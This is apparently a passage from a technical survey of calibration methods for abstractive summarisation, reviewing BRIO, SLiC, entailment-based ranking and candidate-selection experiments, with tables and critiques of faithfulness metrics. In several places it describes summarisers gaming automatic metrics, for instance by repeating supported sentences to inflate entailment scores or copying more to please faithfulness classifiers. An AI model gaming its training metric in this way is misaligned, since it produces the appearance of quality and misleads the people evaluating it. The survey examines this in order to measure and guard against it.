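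Reinforcement learning on ROUGE had shown that a model's score can rise while its summaries get worse. Liu and colleagues tested BRIO for this problem by training another version on candidates sorted by BERTScore.

| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.29 | 27.38 |
| BRIO, sorted by ROUGE | 47.78 | 32.11 |
| BRIO, sorted by BERTScore | 47.53 | 32.59 |

Each version improved almost as much on the other version's training metric as on its own. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come from exploiting the weaknesses of individual metrics. Liu and Liu had made a similar argument for SimCLS, whose BERTScore also rose.

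The argument rules out some kinds of exploitation. A model that had only learned to match the reference's exact wording should gain much less on BERTScore, which gives credit for paraphrase. But ROUGE and BERTScore both compare a summary with the same reference, and neither uses the source document, so both reward a candidate that repeats an unsupported claim from the reference. Agreement between the two metrics cannot reveal this problem, and Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings that might have revealed it.

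A metric that compares the summary with the source article is a better test of faithfulness. *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models* (Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues, 2023) measured how often an entailment model classified the summary as implied by the article. BRIO's rate was lower than PEGASUS's on both XSum (49.76% against 54.00%) and CNN/DailyMail (88.75% against 93.31%), although its ROUGE-1 was higher on both (47.22 against 46.23 on XSum).

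These figures suggest that BRIO became less faithful as its ROUGE improved, but they are not conclusive. BRIO started from BART on CNN/DailyMail, so PEGASUS is not its baseline there. Zablotskaia and colleagues had only lower-case versions of BRIO's summaries, which may have made the entailment model less accurate. BRIO also rephrases more, and entailment models may reject some correct paraphrases. On CNN/DailyMail, 24% of BRIO's word pairs did not occur in the article, compared with 9% of BART's.

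However, Zablotskaia and colleagues found that entailment rose when they trained their own version of SLiC, which also ranks candidates by similarity to the reference. It improved on their starting model on all five datasets they tried, from 48.52% to 51.93% on XSum and by 0.25 to 6.5 percentage points on the others. Ranking by similarity to a reference can evidently make summaries either more or less faithful, and a second metric based on that reference will not show which.

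### SLiC: calibration as a third training stage

Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid training on their evaluation metric because of the over-optimisation that Paulus and Stiennon had found. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) therefore ranks candidates with a score from the summariser itself.

The score resembles BERTScore, but its vectors come from the summariser's decoder after it has read the source. It compares spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens in place of single tokens. If $e_{i:i+n}$ represents the $n$ tokens of the candidate from position $i$, and $e^*_{j:j+n}$ a span of the reference, recall for spans of length $n$ is

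$$R_n=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_j\max_i\,(e^*_{j:j+n})^{\top}e_{i:i+n}$$

Precision is computed in the opposite direction, and the similarity $s$ is the sum of the F1 scores for the four lengths. Calculating $s$ requires no extra model, so it adds very little computation.

Zhao and colleagues found that ranking outputs by the decoder's vectors raised ROUGE scores almost as much as ranking them by ROUGE itself. Average ROUGE across CNN/DailyMail, XSum, SAMSum and RedditTIFU (personal stories summarised by their authors) rose by 3.20% with the decoder's vectors and by 3.26% with ROUGE ranking. Token vectors that ignore context raised it by only 1.64%.

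This protects against exploits that depend on how ROUGE counts words. The score still does not measure faithfulness, because it compares the candidate with the reference, even though the decoder's vectors depend on the source.

Zhao and colleagues then compared four losses. In the table, $y_+$ and $y_-$ are a better and a worse candidate with similarities $s_+$ and $s_-$, the candidates $y_i$ are ordered from best to worst, and $p$ is the probability the summariser assigns to a candidate given the source.

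| Loss | Formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | $\max(0,\beta-\log p(y_+)+\log p(y_-))$ | 4.27% |
| Margin | $\max(0,\beta(s_+-s_-)-\log p(y_+)+\log p(y_-))$ | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank | $\sum_{i<j}\max(0,\beta(j-i)-\log p(y_i)+\log p(y_j))$ | 3.49% |
| Reward | $-\sum_i s(y_i)\,p(y_i)/\sum_k p(y_k)$ | 3.47% |

The rank loss uses one random pair at a time and requires the same gap in log-probability, $\beta$, however close the two candidates are in quality. In the final experiments $\beta$ was 10, so the better candidate had to become $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as probable as the worse one. The margin loss requires a wider gap when the similarities differ more. List-wise ranking is BRIO's loss without length normalisation, and the reward loss is minimum risk training on a fixed set of candidates.

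An improvement of 4.27% is about 1.4 points on an average of 32.2. Zhao and colleagues infer from the result that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the differences between them. The evidence for this is thin, because according to their appendix, four results in different parts of the comparison used the same settings, except perhaps for the learning rate, yet range from 3.20% to 3.96%. That spread is about as large as the difference between the rank and reward losses. The experiment does show that all four losses work.

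They also tried two regularisers: the likelihood loss on the reference, as in BRIO, and the KL divergence between the model in training and the starting model, measured at each token of the reference. The gains were 4.06% and 4.09% respectively, compared with 3.48% without a regulariser, which is 85% of the best result. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that a model trained on ranking alone could no longer generate text. The results may differ because one training run changed its model more than the other, but neither team tested this. Both regularisers are computed only on the reference, so neither directly constrains the model's predictions after a prefix it generated itself.

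The decoding method used to generate the candidates mattered even less. The gain was 3.70% with beam search, 3.26% with diverse beam search, and 3.51% with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. The choice of fine-tuned model to start from mattered more. The gain was 4.93% when starting from the version with the best perplexity and 3.96% from the one with the best ROUGE.

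### Decoding and model size after SLiC

Without length normalisation, the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail dropped from 44.74 to 39.37. After SLiC, the score was 46.49 with normalisation and 46.44 without. Repetition also fell on RedditTIFU, where 0.90% of the fine-tuned model's summaries repeated a phrase back to back, compared with 0.03% for the calibrated model without normalisation. Zhao and colleagues conclude that calibrated models do not need length normalisation or repetition blocking, and the results support that well for the four datasets they tested.

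They then calibrated models of four sizes. The table gives ROUGE-1 with five beams.

| Parameters | CNN/DailyMail before | CNN/DailyMail after | XSum before | XSum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 42.92 | 45.12 | 41.87 | 42.88 |
| 200 million | 44.08 | 46.18 | 45.65 | 46.04 |
| 500 million | 44.78 | 46.55 | 47.26 | 47.88 |
| 2 billion | 45.40 | 47.08 | 48.94 | 49.56 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the calibrated 50-million-parameter model did better than the uncalibrated model ten times its size. On XSum it scored far below the larger model, perhaps because one-sentence summaries depend more on abilities that only larger models have. Zhao and colleagues see no obvious sign that the benefit shrinks as models grow, though the gain on CNN/DailyMail falls slightly, from 2.2 points to 1.7, and their largest model, at 2 billion parameters, is small by 2026 standards.

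With the best settings and longer pretraining, the 2-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-1 score rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on the CNN/DailyMail test set and from 28.73 to 32.03 on RedditTIFU, but by only 0.20 points on XSum. Like Liu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues relied on automatic metrics.

### Ranking by entailment

These losses do not require a comparison with the reference. In 2023, Zablotskaia and colleagues kept SLiC's rank loss and KL regulariser but ranked the candidates by faithfulness, measured as entailment by an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. The summariser was a much smaller T5. Later methods such as BRIDO, GPTRank and SCURank also replace the ranking signal.

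On XSum, the average entailment score rose from 48.52% to 80.01%. The same entailment model ranked the training candidates and scored the final summaries, so this increase mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Human ratings are better evidence. For 100 articles from each dataset, three crowd workers judged whether everything in a summary could be verified in the article and rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. In the table, "controlled" refers to a version that discourages changes in length, and ForumSum is a dataset of internet forum discussions.

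| Dataset | Factual: before | Factual: after | Factual: controlled | Quality: before | Quality: after | Quality: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 67% | 85% | 82% | 2.96 | 3.43 | 3.21 |
| SAMSum | 88% | 93% | 91% | 3.41 | 3.94 | 3.54 |
| RedditTIFU | 88% | 91% | 89% | 3.19 | 3.18 | 3.11 |
| ForumSum | 92% | 89% | 94% | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.48 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 98% | 98% | 98% | 3.62 | 3.70 | 3.78 |

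Calibration greatly improved the model's factuality on XSum, taking it well above the human-written references, which raters found factual only 60% of the time. In one example, the article describes a woman who survived a cheetah attack by playing dead. The fine-tuned model wrote that the cheetah had "mauled to death" a woman who then received a six-figure sum. After calibration, it wrote that she was injured and said she "played dead".

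Elsewhere the changes were much smaller. On ForumSum, factuality and quality both fell slightly after calibration, although Zablotskaia and colleagues write that calibration consistently improved both. A difference of three percentage points is only three articles. Entailment ranking helped most where the starting model made many errors. On CNN/DailyMail there were almost no errors to correct, and most candidates already had high entailment scores, so there was little difference to rank them by.

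The gain came with lower ROUGE scores. On XSum, ROUGE-1 fell from 44.02 to 38.16, as expected if the model stopped guessing the unsupported details that the references contain. On SAMSum, whose references the raters found 94% factual, it still fell from 51.01 to 46.44, and the summaries grew from 18.6 to 30.0 tokens. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of repeated tokens rose from 2.7% to 15.7%. Zablotskaia and colleagues describe this as a way for the model to "cheat". Longer summaries tend to have slightly higher entailment scores, and repeating a supported sentence adds length without adding an error.

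To control length, they multiplied each candidate's log-likelihood in the loss by

$$f_{\mathrm{len}}(y)=1-\left|1-\frac{|y|}{|y^*|}\right|$$

This factor is 1 when the candidate is as long as the reference, 0.5 when it is 50% longer, and 0 when it is twice as long, so candidates of unusual length have less influence on training. The controlled version cut repetition on CNN/DailyMail to 6.1% and brought SAMSum summaries back to 20.6 tokens, while keeping most of the rise in entailment. However, raters gave it lower quality scores than the uncontrolled version on XSum and SAMSum. Either some of the extra length was useful, or the raters simply liked longer summaries, as Stiennon's annotators had.

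Milder training avoided much of the drop in ROUGE and the increase in length. On SAMSum's validation set, the strongest setting raised entailment from 86.7% to 96.1%, but ROUGE-1 fell to 48.9 and the summaries became about 50% longer. A middle setting achieved about half that gain, reaching 91.5% entailment, while ROUGE-1 stayed at 54.5 and the average length grew by less than one token.

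## Which candidates to train on: the controlled experiment of 2023

Calibration methods that rank or contrast candidates need a rule for choosing which ones to train on together. Adams and colleagues compared such rules for two goals, relevance and faithfulness. For each goal, they kept the model, the loss and the pool of candidates fixed and changed only the rule for picking four candidates per source.

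### The datasets and the model

The clinical dataset comes from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Each source consists of all the notes written about a patient between admission and discharge, and each reference is the part of the discharge summary that recounts the stay. The other two datasets pair scientific papers with their abstracts. Adams and colleagues took the biomedical one from earlier work and compiled the chemical one themselves. Nearly three quarters of the chemistry papers also came from PubMed, so these two datasets are more similar than their names suggest.

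| | Clinical | Chemical | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 41,705 | 115,956 | 119,924 |
| Test examples | 1,861 | 2,000 | 6,658 |
| Tokens per source | 8,175 | 5,364 | 3,092 |
| Tokens per reference | 416 | 216 | 205 |
| ROUGE-1 after fine-tuning | 25.15 | 45.47 | 48.01 |

The 2023 experiment began by fine-tuning two models designed for long documents, PRIMERA and LongT5. Only PRIMERA was then calibrated, because it did better on most measures. The ROUGE scores in the table are PRIMERA's. Both models read at most 4,096 tokens, which is about half of an average hospital record. If only the unread half supports a statement, the model would have to generate it without seeing the evidence.

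### Pools of candidates and the limit of four

The relevance pool held 20 candidates per source, ten from each fine-tuned model, generated by diverse beam search. The faithfulness pool held 66. Six were positives: the reference and five GPT-3 paraphrases of it. Adams and colleagues made the other 60 by corrupting the reference with mask-and-fill and swaps, which CLIFF also used. They masked 25% or 75% of the noun phrases and filled the gaps with a biomedical language model, and they swapped half or all of the names and numbers for others from the source or elsewhere in the dataset.

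Memory limited each set to four candidates, even with one source at a time and half-precision numbers, because the processor has to keep intermediate results for every candidate until it has computed the gradient. For relevance, a set could be any four candidates from the pool, which allows 4,845 sets per source. For faithfulness, a set had two positives and two negatives, which allows 15 × 1,770 = 26,550 sets.

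The relevance runs used BRIO's ranking loss, and the faithfulness runs used a contrastive loss like CLIFF's. Both also kept the likelihood loss on the reference. Training lasted at most 10,000 steps, with eight sources per step.

### Scores in standard deviations

The relevance score combines ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore against the reference. The faithfulness score combines BARTScore, BERTScore against the source, and a new metric, FactScore. To compute FactScore, Adams and colleagues match each summary sentence with one to five source sentences. A classifier trained on 1,409 expert-annotated scientific claims then estimates the probability that the source sentences support the summary sentence. FactScore is the average of these probabilities over the summary.

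The component metrics have different scales, so each one is normalised before they are combined:

$$z=\frac{m-\mu_{\mathrm{FT}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{FT}}}$$

Here $m$ is the metric's value for a summary, and $\mu_{\mathrm{FT}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{FT}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the fine-tuned model's scores on the test set. A result of 0 means no change from the fine-tuned model, and 0.1 means a small improvement, a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would move a typical summary from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

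Each dataset has its own standard deviations, so a gain of 0.2 on hospital records is not necessarily larger in ROUGE points than a gain of 0.1 on chemistry papers.

### Which sets improved relevance

The table defines the 14 selection strategies and gives the change in the relevance score after calibration with each.

| Strategy | Candidates selected | Clinical | Chemical | Biomedical | Average |
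|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any four | 0.220 | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.110 |
| Extreme quality | best and worst by relevance | 0.263 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.117 |
| Average quality | middle of the ranking | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Minimum quality | four worst | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| High quality | four best | 0.218 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.098 |
| Maximum margin | widest gaps in relevance | 0.235 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 0.110 |
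| Minimum margin | narrowest gaps in relevance | 0.158 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.067 |
| Maximum diversity | least similar wording | 0.274 | 0.054 | 0.015 | 0.114 |
| Minimum diversity | most similar wording | 0.275 | −0.049 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| Extreme beams | top two and bottom two beams | 0.260 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.106 |
| Top beams | four highest in beam order | 0.287 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.128 |
| Bottom beams | four lowest in beam order | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.062 |
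| Maximum length | four longest | 0.255 | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.108 |
| Minimum length | four shortest | 0.181 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.085 |

Training on top beams gave the best results on average, and training on bottom beams gave some of the worst. Top beams did better than bottom beams in all three datasets, but the clinical results account for about 94% of the difference. Top beams also tend to be more relevant, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of likelihood from that of quality.

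Adams and colleagues therefore also measured how closely PRIMERA's beam order agreed with the relevance ranking before calibration. On the clinical data, this agreement correlated at 0.52 with relevance after calibration, slightly higher than the 0.45 for the candidates' average beam position. Models that had learned to rank the best candidate nearer the top also tended to write more relevant summaries. Adams and colleagues conclude that the model already ranks a good set for relevance fairly well before calibration and very well afterwards.

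The metric margin of a set is the average difference in relevance score between neighbours in the ranking. If $q$ is the relevance score and $y_1$ to $y_4$ are the candidates from best to worst, the margin is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big(q(y_i)-q(y_{i+1})\big)=\frac{q(y_1)-q(y_4)}{3}$$

The middle scores cancel when the gaps are added, so the margin depends only on the best and worst candidates. With scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.0, the gaps are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, and their average is 0.9/3 = 0.3. A maximum-margin set must therefore contain the best and worst candidates in the pool, as an extreme-quality set does, so the two strategies' similar results (0.110 and 0.117) are unsurprising.

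Maximum margin beat minimum margin on every dataset. Adams and colleagues had expected this because ROUGE and BERTScore are noisy. A large difference in score between two candidates is more likely than a tiny one to reflect a real difference in quality, since a tiny one may be an accident of wording.

Adams and colleagues also compared the 14 strategies by the average margin of the sets they produced. This margin had a correlation with relevance after calibration of 0.48 on clinical, 0.29 on chemical and 0.38 on biomedical data. The average relevance of the candidates had correlations of 0.12, −0.10 and −0.51. They infer that the differences within a set matter more than its overall quality.

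With 14 points, a correlation must reach about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level. None of the margin correlations is that large, although three positive values are more persuasive than one. The biomedical correlation of −0.51 is larger in magnitude than any of them and, if real, means that better candidates made training less effective there. Margin also cannot be the whole explanation, because minimum-margin sets, which have the smallest possible gaps, did better on average than sets from the middle of the ranking (0.067 against 0.024).

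Adams and colleagues measured diversity with self-BLEU, which counts the word sequences that candidates share. Diverse sets did better on average (0.114 against 0.082), but only because of the chemical data. On the other two datasets, the least diverse sets did as well or slightly better. Across all strategies, the correlations between diversity and later relevance were 0.21, 0.51 and 0.10. Diversity is also linked to margin, because summaries with similar wording tend to get similar scores.

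### Which sets improved faithfulness

The nine strategies for faithfulness choose positives and negatives separately. The table gives the change in the faithfulness score.

| Strategy | Positives and negatives selected | Clinical | Chemical | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two of each | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Average quality | middling faithfulness | 0.160 | 0.037 | 0.169 | 0.122 |
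| Maximum margin | most faithful positives, least faithful negatives | 0.313 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| Minimum margin | least faithful positives, most faithful negatives | 0.297 | 0.112 | 0.039 | 0.149 |
| Maximum diversity | least similar wording within each pair | 0.290 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.121 |
| Minimum diversity | most similar wording within each pair | 0.315 | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.170 |
| Easy | likeliest positives, least likely negatives | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
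| Hard | least likely positives, likeliest negatives | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Maximum extractive gap | positives that copy most, negatives that copy least | 0.278 | 0.046 | 0.067 | 0.131 |

On average, hard sets improved faithfulness the most and easy sets the least. The paper's text gives the average for easy sets as −0.083, but the three values in its table average +0.083, which means easy sets still improved faithfulness.

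"Hard" and "easy" describe the likelihoods that PRIMERA assigned before calibration. The likelihood gap is the average log-likelihood per token of the positives minus that of the negatives. If the positives average −1.2 and the negatives −0.8, the gap is −0.4, which means the model assigns higher likelihood to the corrupted summaries than to the good ones. On chemistry, the correlation between this gap and faithfulness after calibration was −0.91. This is strong even for nine data points, where a correlation beyond about ±0.67 would be significant.

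The result is less general than this correlation suggests. Chemistry accounts for about three quarters of the difference between hard and easy sets. On the clinical data, the two showed almost no difference (0.174 and 0.177), and both were below the clinical average of 0.237.

Narrow margins did better than wide ones on average, the reverse of the result for relevance. Adams and colleagues had expected moderate corruption to work best, because a model cannot tell apart summaries that are almost the same and learns little from negatives that are obviously wrong. The chemical and biomedical results fit the second reason, but the clinical results point slightly the other way.

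The least diverse sets of negatives did better on all three datasets, although Adams and colleagues had also expected diverse negatives to help by covering more kinds of error. This result is more consistent than the one for hard and easy sets, but they place much more emphasis on likelihood.

One possible reason is that these strategies select some of the same candidates. A reference with a quarter of its noun phrases replaced keeps most of its wording, so two such negatives will resemble each other and stay close to the reference in faithfulness score. The replacements come from a language model and are meant to be plausible, so PRIMERA may also assign these negatives fairly high probability. A low-diversity set could therefore be a hard set with a narrow margin, and the experiment cannot show which property helps.

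The paper's abstract also states that the best negatives are extractive, but no strategy selected them. The only related test used negatives that copied little from the source text, and its result (0.131) was almost the same as the average for all strategies (0.133).

### Random selection and noise between runs

Random selection needs no metric, likelihoods or search through thousands of subsets. For relevance, it tied for fourth among 14 strategies and came first on chemistry. Top beams scored 0.018 higher on average, entirely because of the clinical data. For faithfulness, random selection came fifth of nine, 0.051 behind hard sets. Most of that difference came from chemistry, and on biomedical papers random sets did better than hard ones (0.165 against 0.147).

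Random relevance sets probably do well because they have fairly wide margins. Four candidates drawn at random from a ranking of 20 span, on average, 12.6 of the 19 steps from best to worst. The sets also vary from source to source, so the model trains on more than one kind of comparison.

Some of the differences between strategies may be due to chance. Adams and colleagues report one result for each strategy and dataset, with no additional random seeds, error bars or significance tests. Testing 23 strategies on three datasets took 69 training runs of about a day each, so repeating each run once would have taken about another 69 days of processor time.

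If a score has a standard deviation of 1, its mean over 2,000 test papers has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{2000}$, or about 0.022, so differences of one or two hundredths on the chemical data could come from the choice of test papers alone. The differences between hard and easy sets on the chemical data (0.213) and between top and bottom beams on the clinical data (0.186) are far too large for that. Random variation in training could still have contributed to them, and only repeated runs would show how much. Zhao and colleagues' results with SLiC varied noticeably between runs with nearly the same settings.

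Adams and colleagues also saved the model every 1,000 steps, kept the version with the highest validation score on the metric they were trying to improve, and reported the same metric on the test set. Using separate data guards against choosing a version that scored well by luck, but not against choosing the one that best exploits the metric. Their human evaluation compared only three models, too few to check the ranking of the strategies.

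Adams and colleagues could not vary one property of a contrast set while holding the others constant, so they claim only to have identified trends rather than causes. The same caution applies to the paper's main recommendations, since likelihood, margin, diversity and quality all changed together.

### Why surprise may help one goal and hurt the other

Adams and colleagues call a set surprising when the model's likelihoods conflict with the order or labels of the candidates. Training on surprising sets seemed to improve faithfulness but hurt relevance. They suggest this is because the two losses affect the model in different ways.

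Suppose four candidates, from most to least relevant, have length-normalised log-likelihoods of −0.50, −0.52, −0.54 and −0.56. With the margin of 0.001 per rank that Adams and colleagues used, every pair is already in the right order by a sufficient distance, so the ranking loss is zero. If the likelihoods are in the opposite order, all six pairs contribute:

$$3(0.02+0.001)+2(0.04+0.002)+(0.06+0.003)=0.21$$

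Training then pushes the least relevant candidate down in three pairs. The model also assigns this candidate the highest probability, so it may be close to what the model would normally write. Large updates of this kind change the output directly and, Adams and colleagues suggest, may move the model too far from what it learned in fine-tuning. Complete agreement cannot be ideal either, because the ranking loss has nothing to correct in a set that the model already ranks perfectly.

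The contrastive loss changes the probabilities only indirectly, so a surprising set may do less damage. It may also be more useful, because a corrupted summary to which the model assigns high probability resembles a mistake the model could make. Learning to separate the reference from an improbable corruption may not change the model's output.

The reliability of the labels could also explain the results. In the faithfulness experiment, the negatives were deliberately corrupted, so a model that ranks one above a positive is usually wrong. In the relevance experiment, candidates are ranked by their overlap with a single reference. When the model ranks them differently, the error may be in the metric, particularly if the scores are close. Surprising relevance sets could therefore contain more misleading comparisons.

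The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right, because each goal had its own loss, metric and kind of candidate. Adams and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether the objective or the metric is responsible. A clearer test would apply the ranking loss to corrupted references and the contrastive loss to model outputs sorted by relevance, with both hard and easy sets for each. Zablotskaia and colleagues combined a likelihood ranking loss with a faithfulness metric, but did not compare surprising sets with unsurprising ones.

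In his 2024 thesis, Adams says that developers can combine this work on candidate selection with any objective, including BRIO, SLiC and PPO. Choosing candidates carefully carries over to other methods, but the advice to use surprising sets for faithfulness may not, because he tested it with only one loss. He also notes that the experiment did not include large language models as summarisers.

### Larger gains where the references are worst

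Calibration helped most on the clinical data, whose references often contain claims that the notes do not support. Averaged over all strategies, relevance rose by 0.211 there, compared with 0.044 on chemistry and 0.027 on biomedicine. Faithfulness rose by 0.237, compared with 0.072 and 0.089. Adams and colleagues conclude that calibration is most useful when references are noisy.

For relevance, they suggest that training on model outputs dilutes the noise in the references. They find the faithfulness result harder to explain, because the positives are the same faulty references and their paraphrases. CLIFF had the same weakness on XSum.

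The three datasets also differ in much more than reference quality. PRIMERA's clinical ROUGE-1 of 25.15 left more room for improvement, and its clinical summaries were much shorter than the references, so longer summaries alone could have raised the overlap. A full run of 10,000 steps covered 80,000 sources, almost two passes through the clinical data but less than one through either of the others. With only three datasets, any of these differences could explain the pattern.

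A more serious problem with the faithfulness gain is that FactScore barely distinguishes good clinical candidates from corrupted ones. The table gives the average FactScore for each kind of candidate.

| Candidate | Clinical | Chemical | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3 paraphrase | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Mask-and-fill, 25% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Mask-and-fill, 75% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
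| Half of names and numbers swapped, from source | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| All swapped, from source | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Half swapped, from elsewhere | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| All swapped, from elsewhere | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| PRIMERA output | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| LongT5 output | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Replacing every name and number in the hospital summaries left the classifier's average score unchanged at 0.52. On the two scientific datasets, the same change lowered the score by 0.07 to 0.11. The most likely reason is that the classifier was trained on claims in scientific papers, which look very different from a doctor's account of a hospital stay. Even on scientific papers, light masking lowered the score by only 0.01.

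On the clinical and chemical data, the table also shows identical FactScores for swaps from the source and swaps from elsewhere at both levels of corruption. Adams and colleagues report identical relevance and copying statistics for them too. Two separate procedures would rarely agree so closely, so either the table contains an error or the two sets of candidates were not really different.

FactScore, one of the three parts of the faithfulness score, cannot detect a swapped drug or dose, and a model could raise it by copying more. Part of the clinical gain of 0.237 may therefore not reflect better support from the source. BARTScore and BERTScore may separate the clinical candidates better, but Adams and colleagues do not report how these metrics score each kind of corruption.

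Later work by Adams gives further reason to doubt the metrics. Six clinicians checked 29 machine-written summaries of hospital stays from another dataset against the patients' notes. Although the summaries copied heavily from the notes, the clinicians found incorrect claims and critical omissions that existing metrics missed.

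## Faithfulness against relevance, length and copying (2022–2023)

A summariser can score higher on faithfulness without getting better at restating its source. It can copy whole sentences or write less, both of which leave fewer chances to make errors. Both may also make the summary less relevant, so a gain in faithfulness is hard to interpret without also measuring copying, length and relevance.

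### Comparing summaries that copy equally

Researchers measure copying in two ways, both based on the runs of words that a summary shares with its source. If $F$ is the set of copied runs, $|f|$ the number of words in a run and $|y|$ the number of words in the summary, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|,\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|^2$$

Suppose a ten-word summary copies one run of six words and another of two from the source. Its coverage is 0.8 and its density is (36 + 4)/10 = 4. If the same eight words came from eight separate places in the source, coverage would still be 0.8, but density would fall to 0.8.

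*FEQA* had already reported that errors become more frequent as summaries copy less. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, asked how much of the apparent progress on faithfulness came from copying more. They used Gigaword and WikiHow, a collection of how-to paragraphs with one-sentence summaries, and built a control in three steps:

1. Sort the training examples by the coverage of their references and divide them into quarters.
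2. Fine-tune a separate BART model on each quarter, adding nothing to improve faithfulness.
3. Ask three crowd workers to judge each model's summaries of 200 articles, and plot the percentage of "faithful" judgements against coverage.

Of the four control models on Gigaword, the one that copied least had a coverage of 50.25% and was faithful 71.83% of the time, while the one that copied most had a coverage of 86.94% and was faithful 89.17% of the time. A method improves what Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness only if it lies above the curve through these four models.

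They tested loss truncation and a method based on DAE, a model that checks each grammatical link in a summary against the source. The DAE method trains the summariser only on the reference words that pass this check. In the table, the gap is the distance from the control curve, using straight lines between neighbouring control models. (For WikiHow, the gaps assume that one of the paper's tables has its coverage and faithfulness columns swapped, as the other tables imply.)

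| System | Gigaword: coverage | Faithful | Gap | WikiHow: coverage | Faithful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all data | 76.12 | 83.33 | −3.8 | 82.76 | 86.94 | −1.2 |
| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | −0.6 | 84.93 | 87.84 | −0.9 |
| DAE | 78.23 | 86.33 | −1.2 | 84.15 | 88.83 | +0.3 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | +2.5 | 78.67 | 87.84 | +1.2 |

Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the two earlier methods improved faithfulness mostly by copying more, but the Gigaword figures do not quite support this. Loss truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points, which corresponds to only about 0.6 points of faithfulness on the control curve, yet its faithfulness rose by 3.8 points. The figures do support the narrower claim that training on references with high coverage works about as well as either method. Training on such references also changes more than the amount of copying, because references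 that share more words with their sources probably contain fewer unsupported details. Gaps of about a point could be noise, since even 600 independent judgements per system would leave a standard error of about 1.4 points.

The selector in the last row, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, scores the four control models' summaries with a version of FactCC fine-tuned on the human judgements, then picks the one that copies least among those above a threshold. On both datasets it was more faithful than ordinary BART while copying less. With human judgements in place of FactCC, a similar choice on Gigaword would be faithful 98.00% of the time at a coverage of 63.55%, so at least one of the four models had written a faithful summary for nearly every article. This is encouraging for calibration, which needs good candidates in its pool.

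### Metrics that favour copying

Calibration usually relies on automatic metrics to find the faithful candidates, and these metrics can reward copying instead of faithfulness. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared two of them, FactCC and DAE, with the SummEval ratings of 16 systems on CNN/DailyMail. FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgements of faithfulness and 0.59 with density, a measure of copying. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone predicted the human judgements about as well as DAE and significantly better than FactCC.

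Durmus and colleagues call density a spurious correlate because it correlates with faithfulness across a mixed collection of systems but cannot distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. To test whether the learned metrics had the same weakness, they measured how often each one identified the more faithful of two systems. They then repeated this on systems with a human faithfulness rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30.

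| Metric | All pairs | Faithful, less extractive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC, rebuilt on Electra | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among the faithful, less extractive systems, which included the best abstractive summarisers of the time, all the existing metrics did worse than chance. The group is small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and a system with a density just under 30 can still copy whole sentences. Even so, a metric that looks reliable across all systems may be useless for comparing the good ones.

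The last row of the table shows a possible remedy. Durmus and colleagues trained a faithfulness classifier built on Electra, a pretrained network, and added a second output that predicts density from the network's internal representation. Training reverses the gradient from this second output before it reaches the shared network, so each update makes density harder to predict. The metric's correlation with density fell to 0.28, and its accuracy on the difficult group rose from 27.7% to 59.2%, which is still only moderately better than chance.

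Human-written summaries can score badly on such metrics because they copy little. Fu and colleagues found that the CNN/DailyMail references scored 41.43 on FactCC, while summaries by a small BART model scored 82.70. Some of the references contain unsupported claims, so part of this gap may reflect real errors. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) show more generally that scoring a text without a reference is equivalent to using one text-generating model to evaluate another. The evaluating model is then biased towards models similar to itself, and can rate better texts lower, including human-written ones. They recommend using such metrics to diagnose a model's behaviour, not to measure progress. Calibration goes further and trains the model on the scores.

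### Errors in summaries made only of copied text

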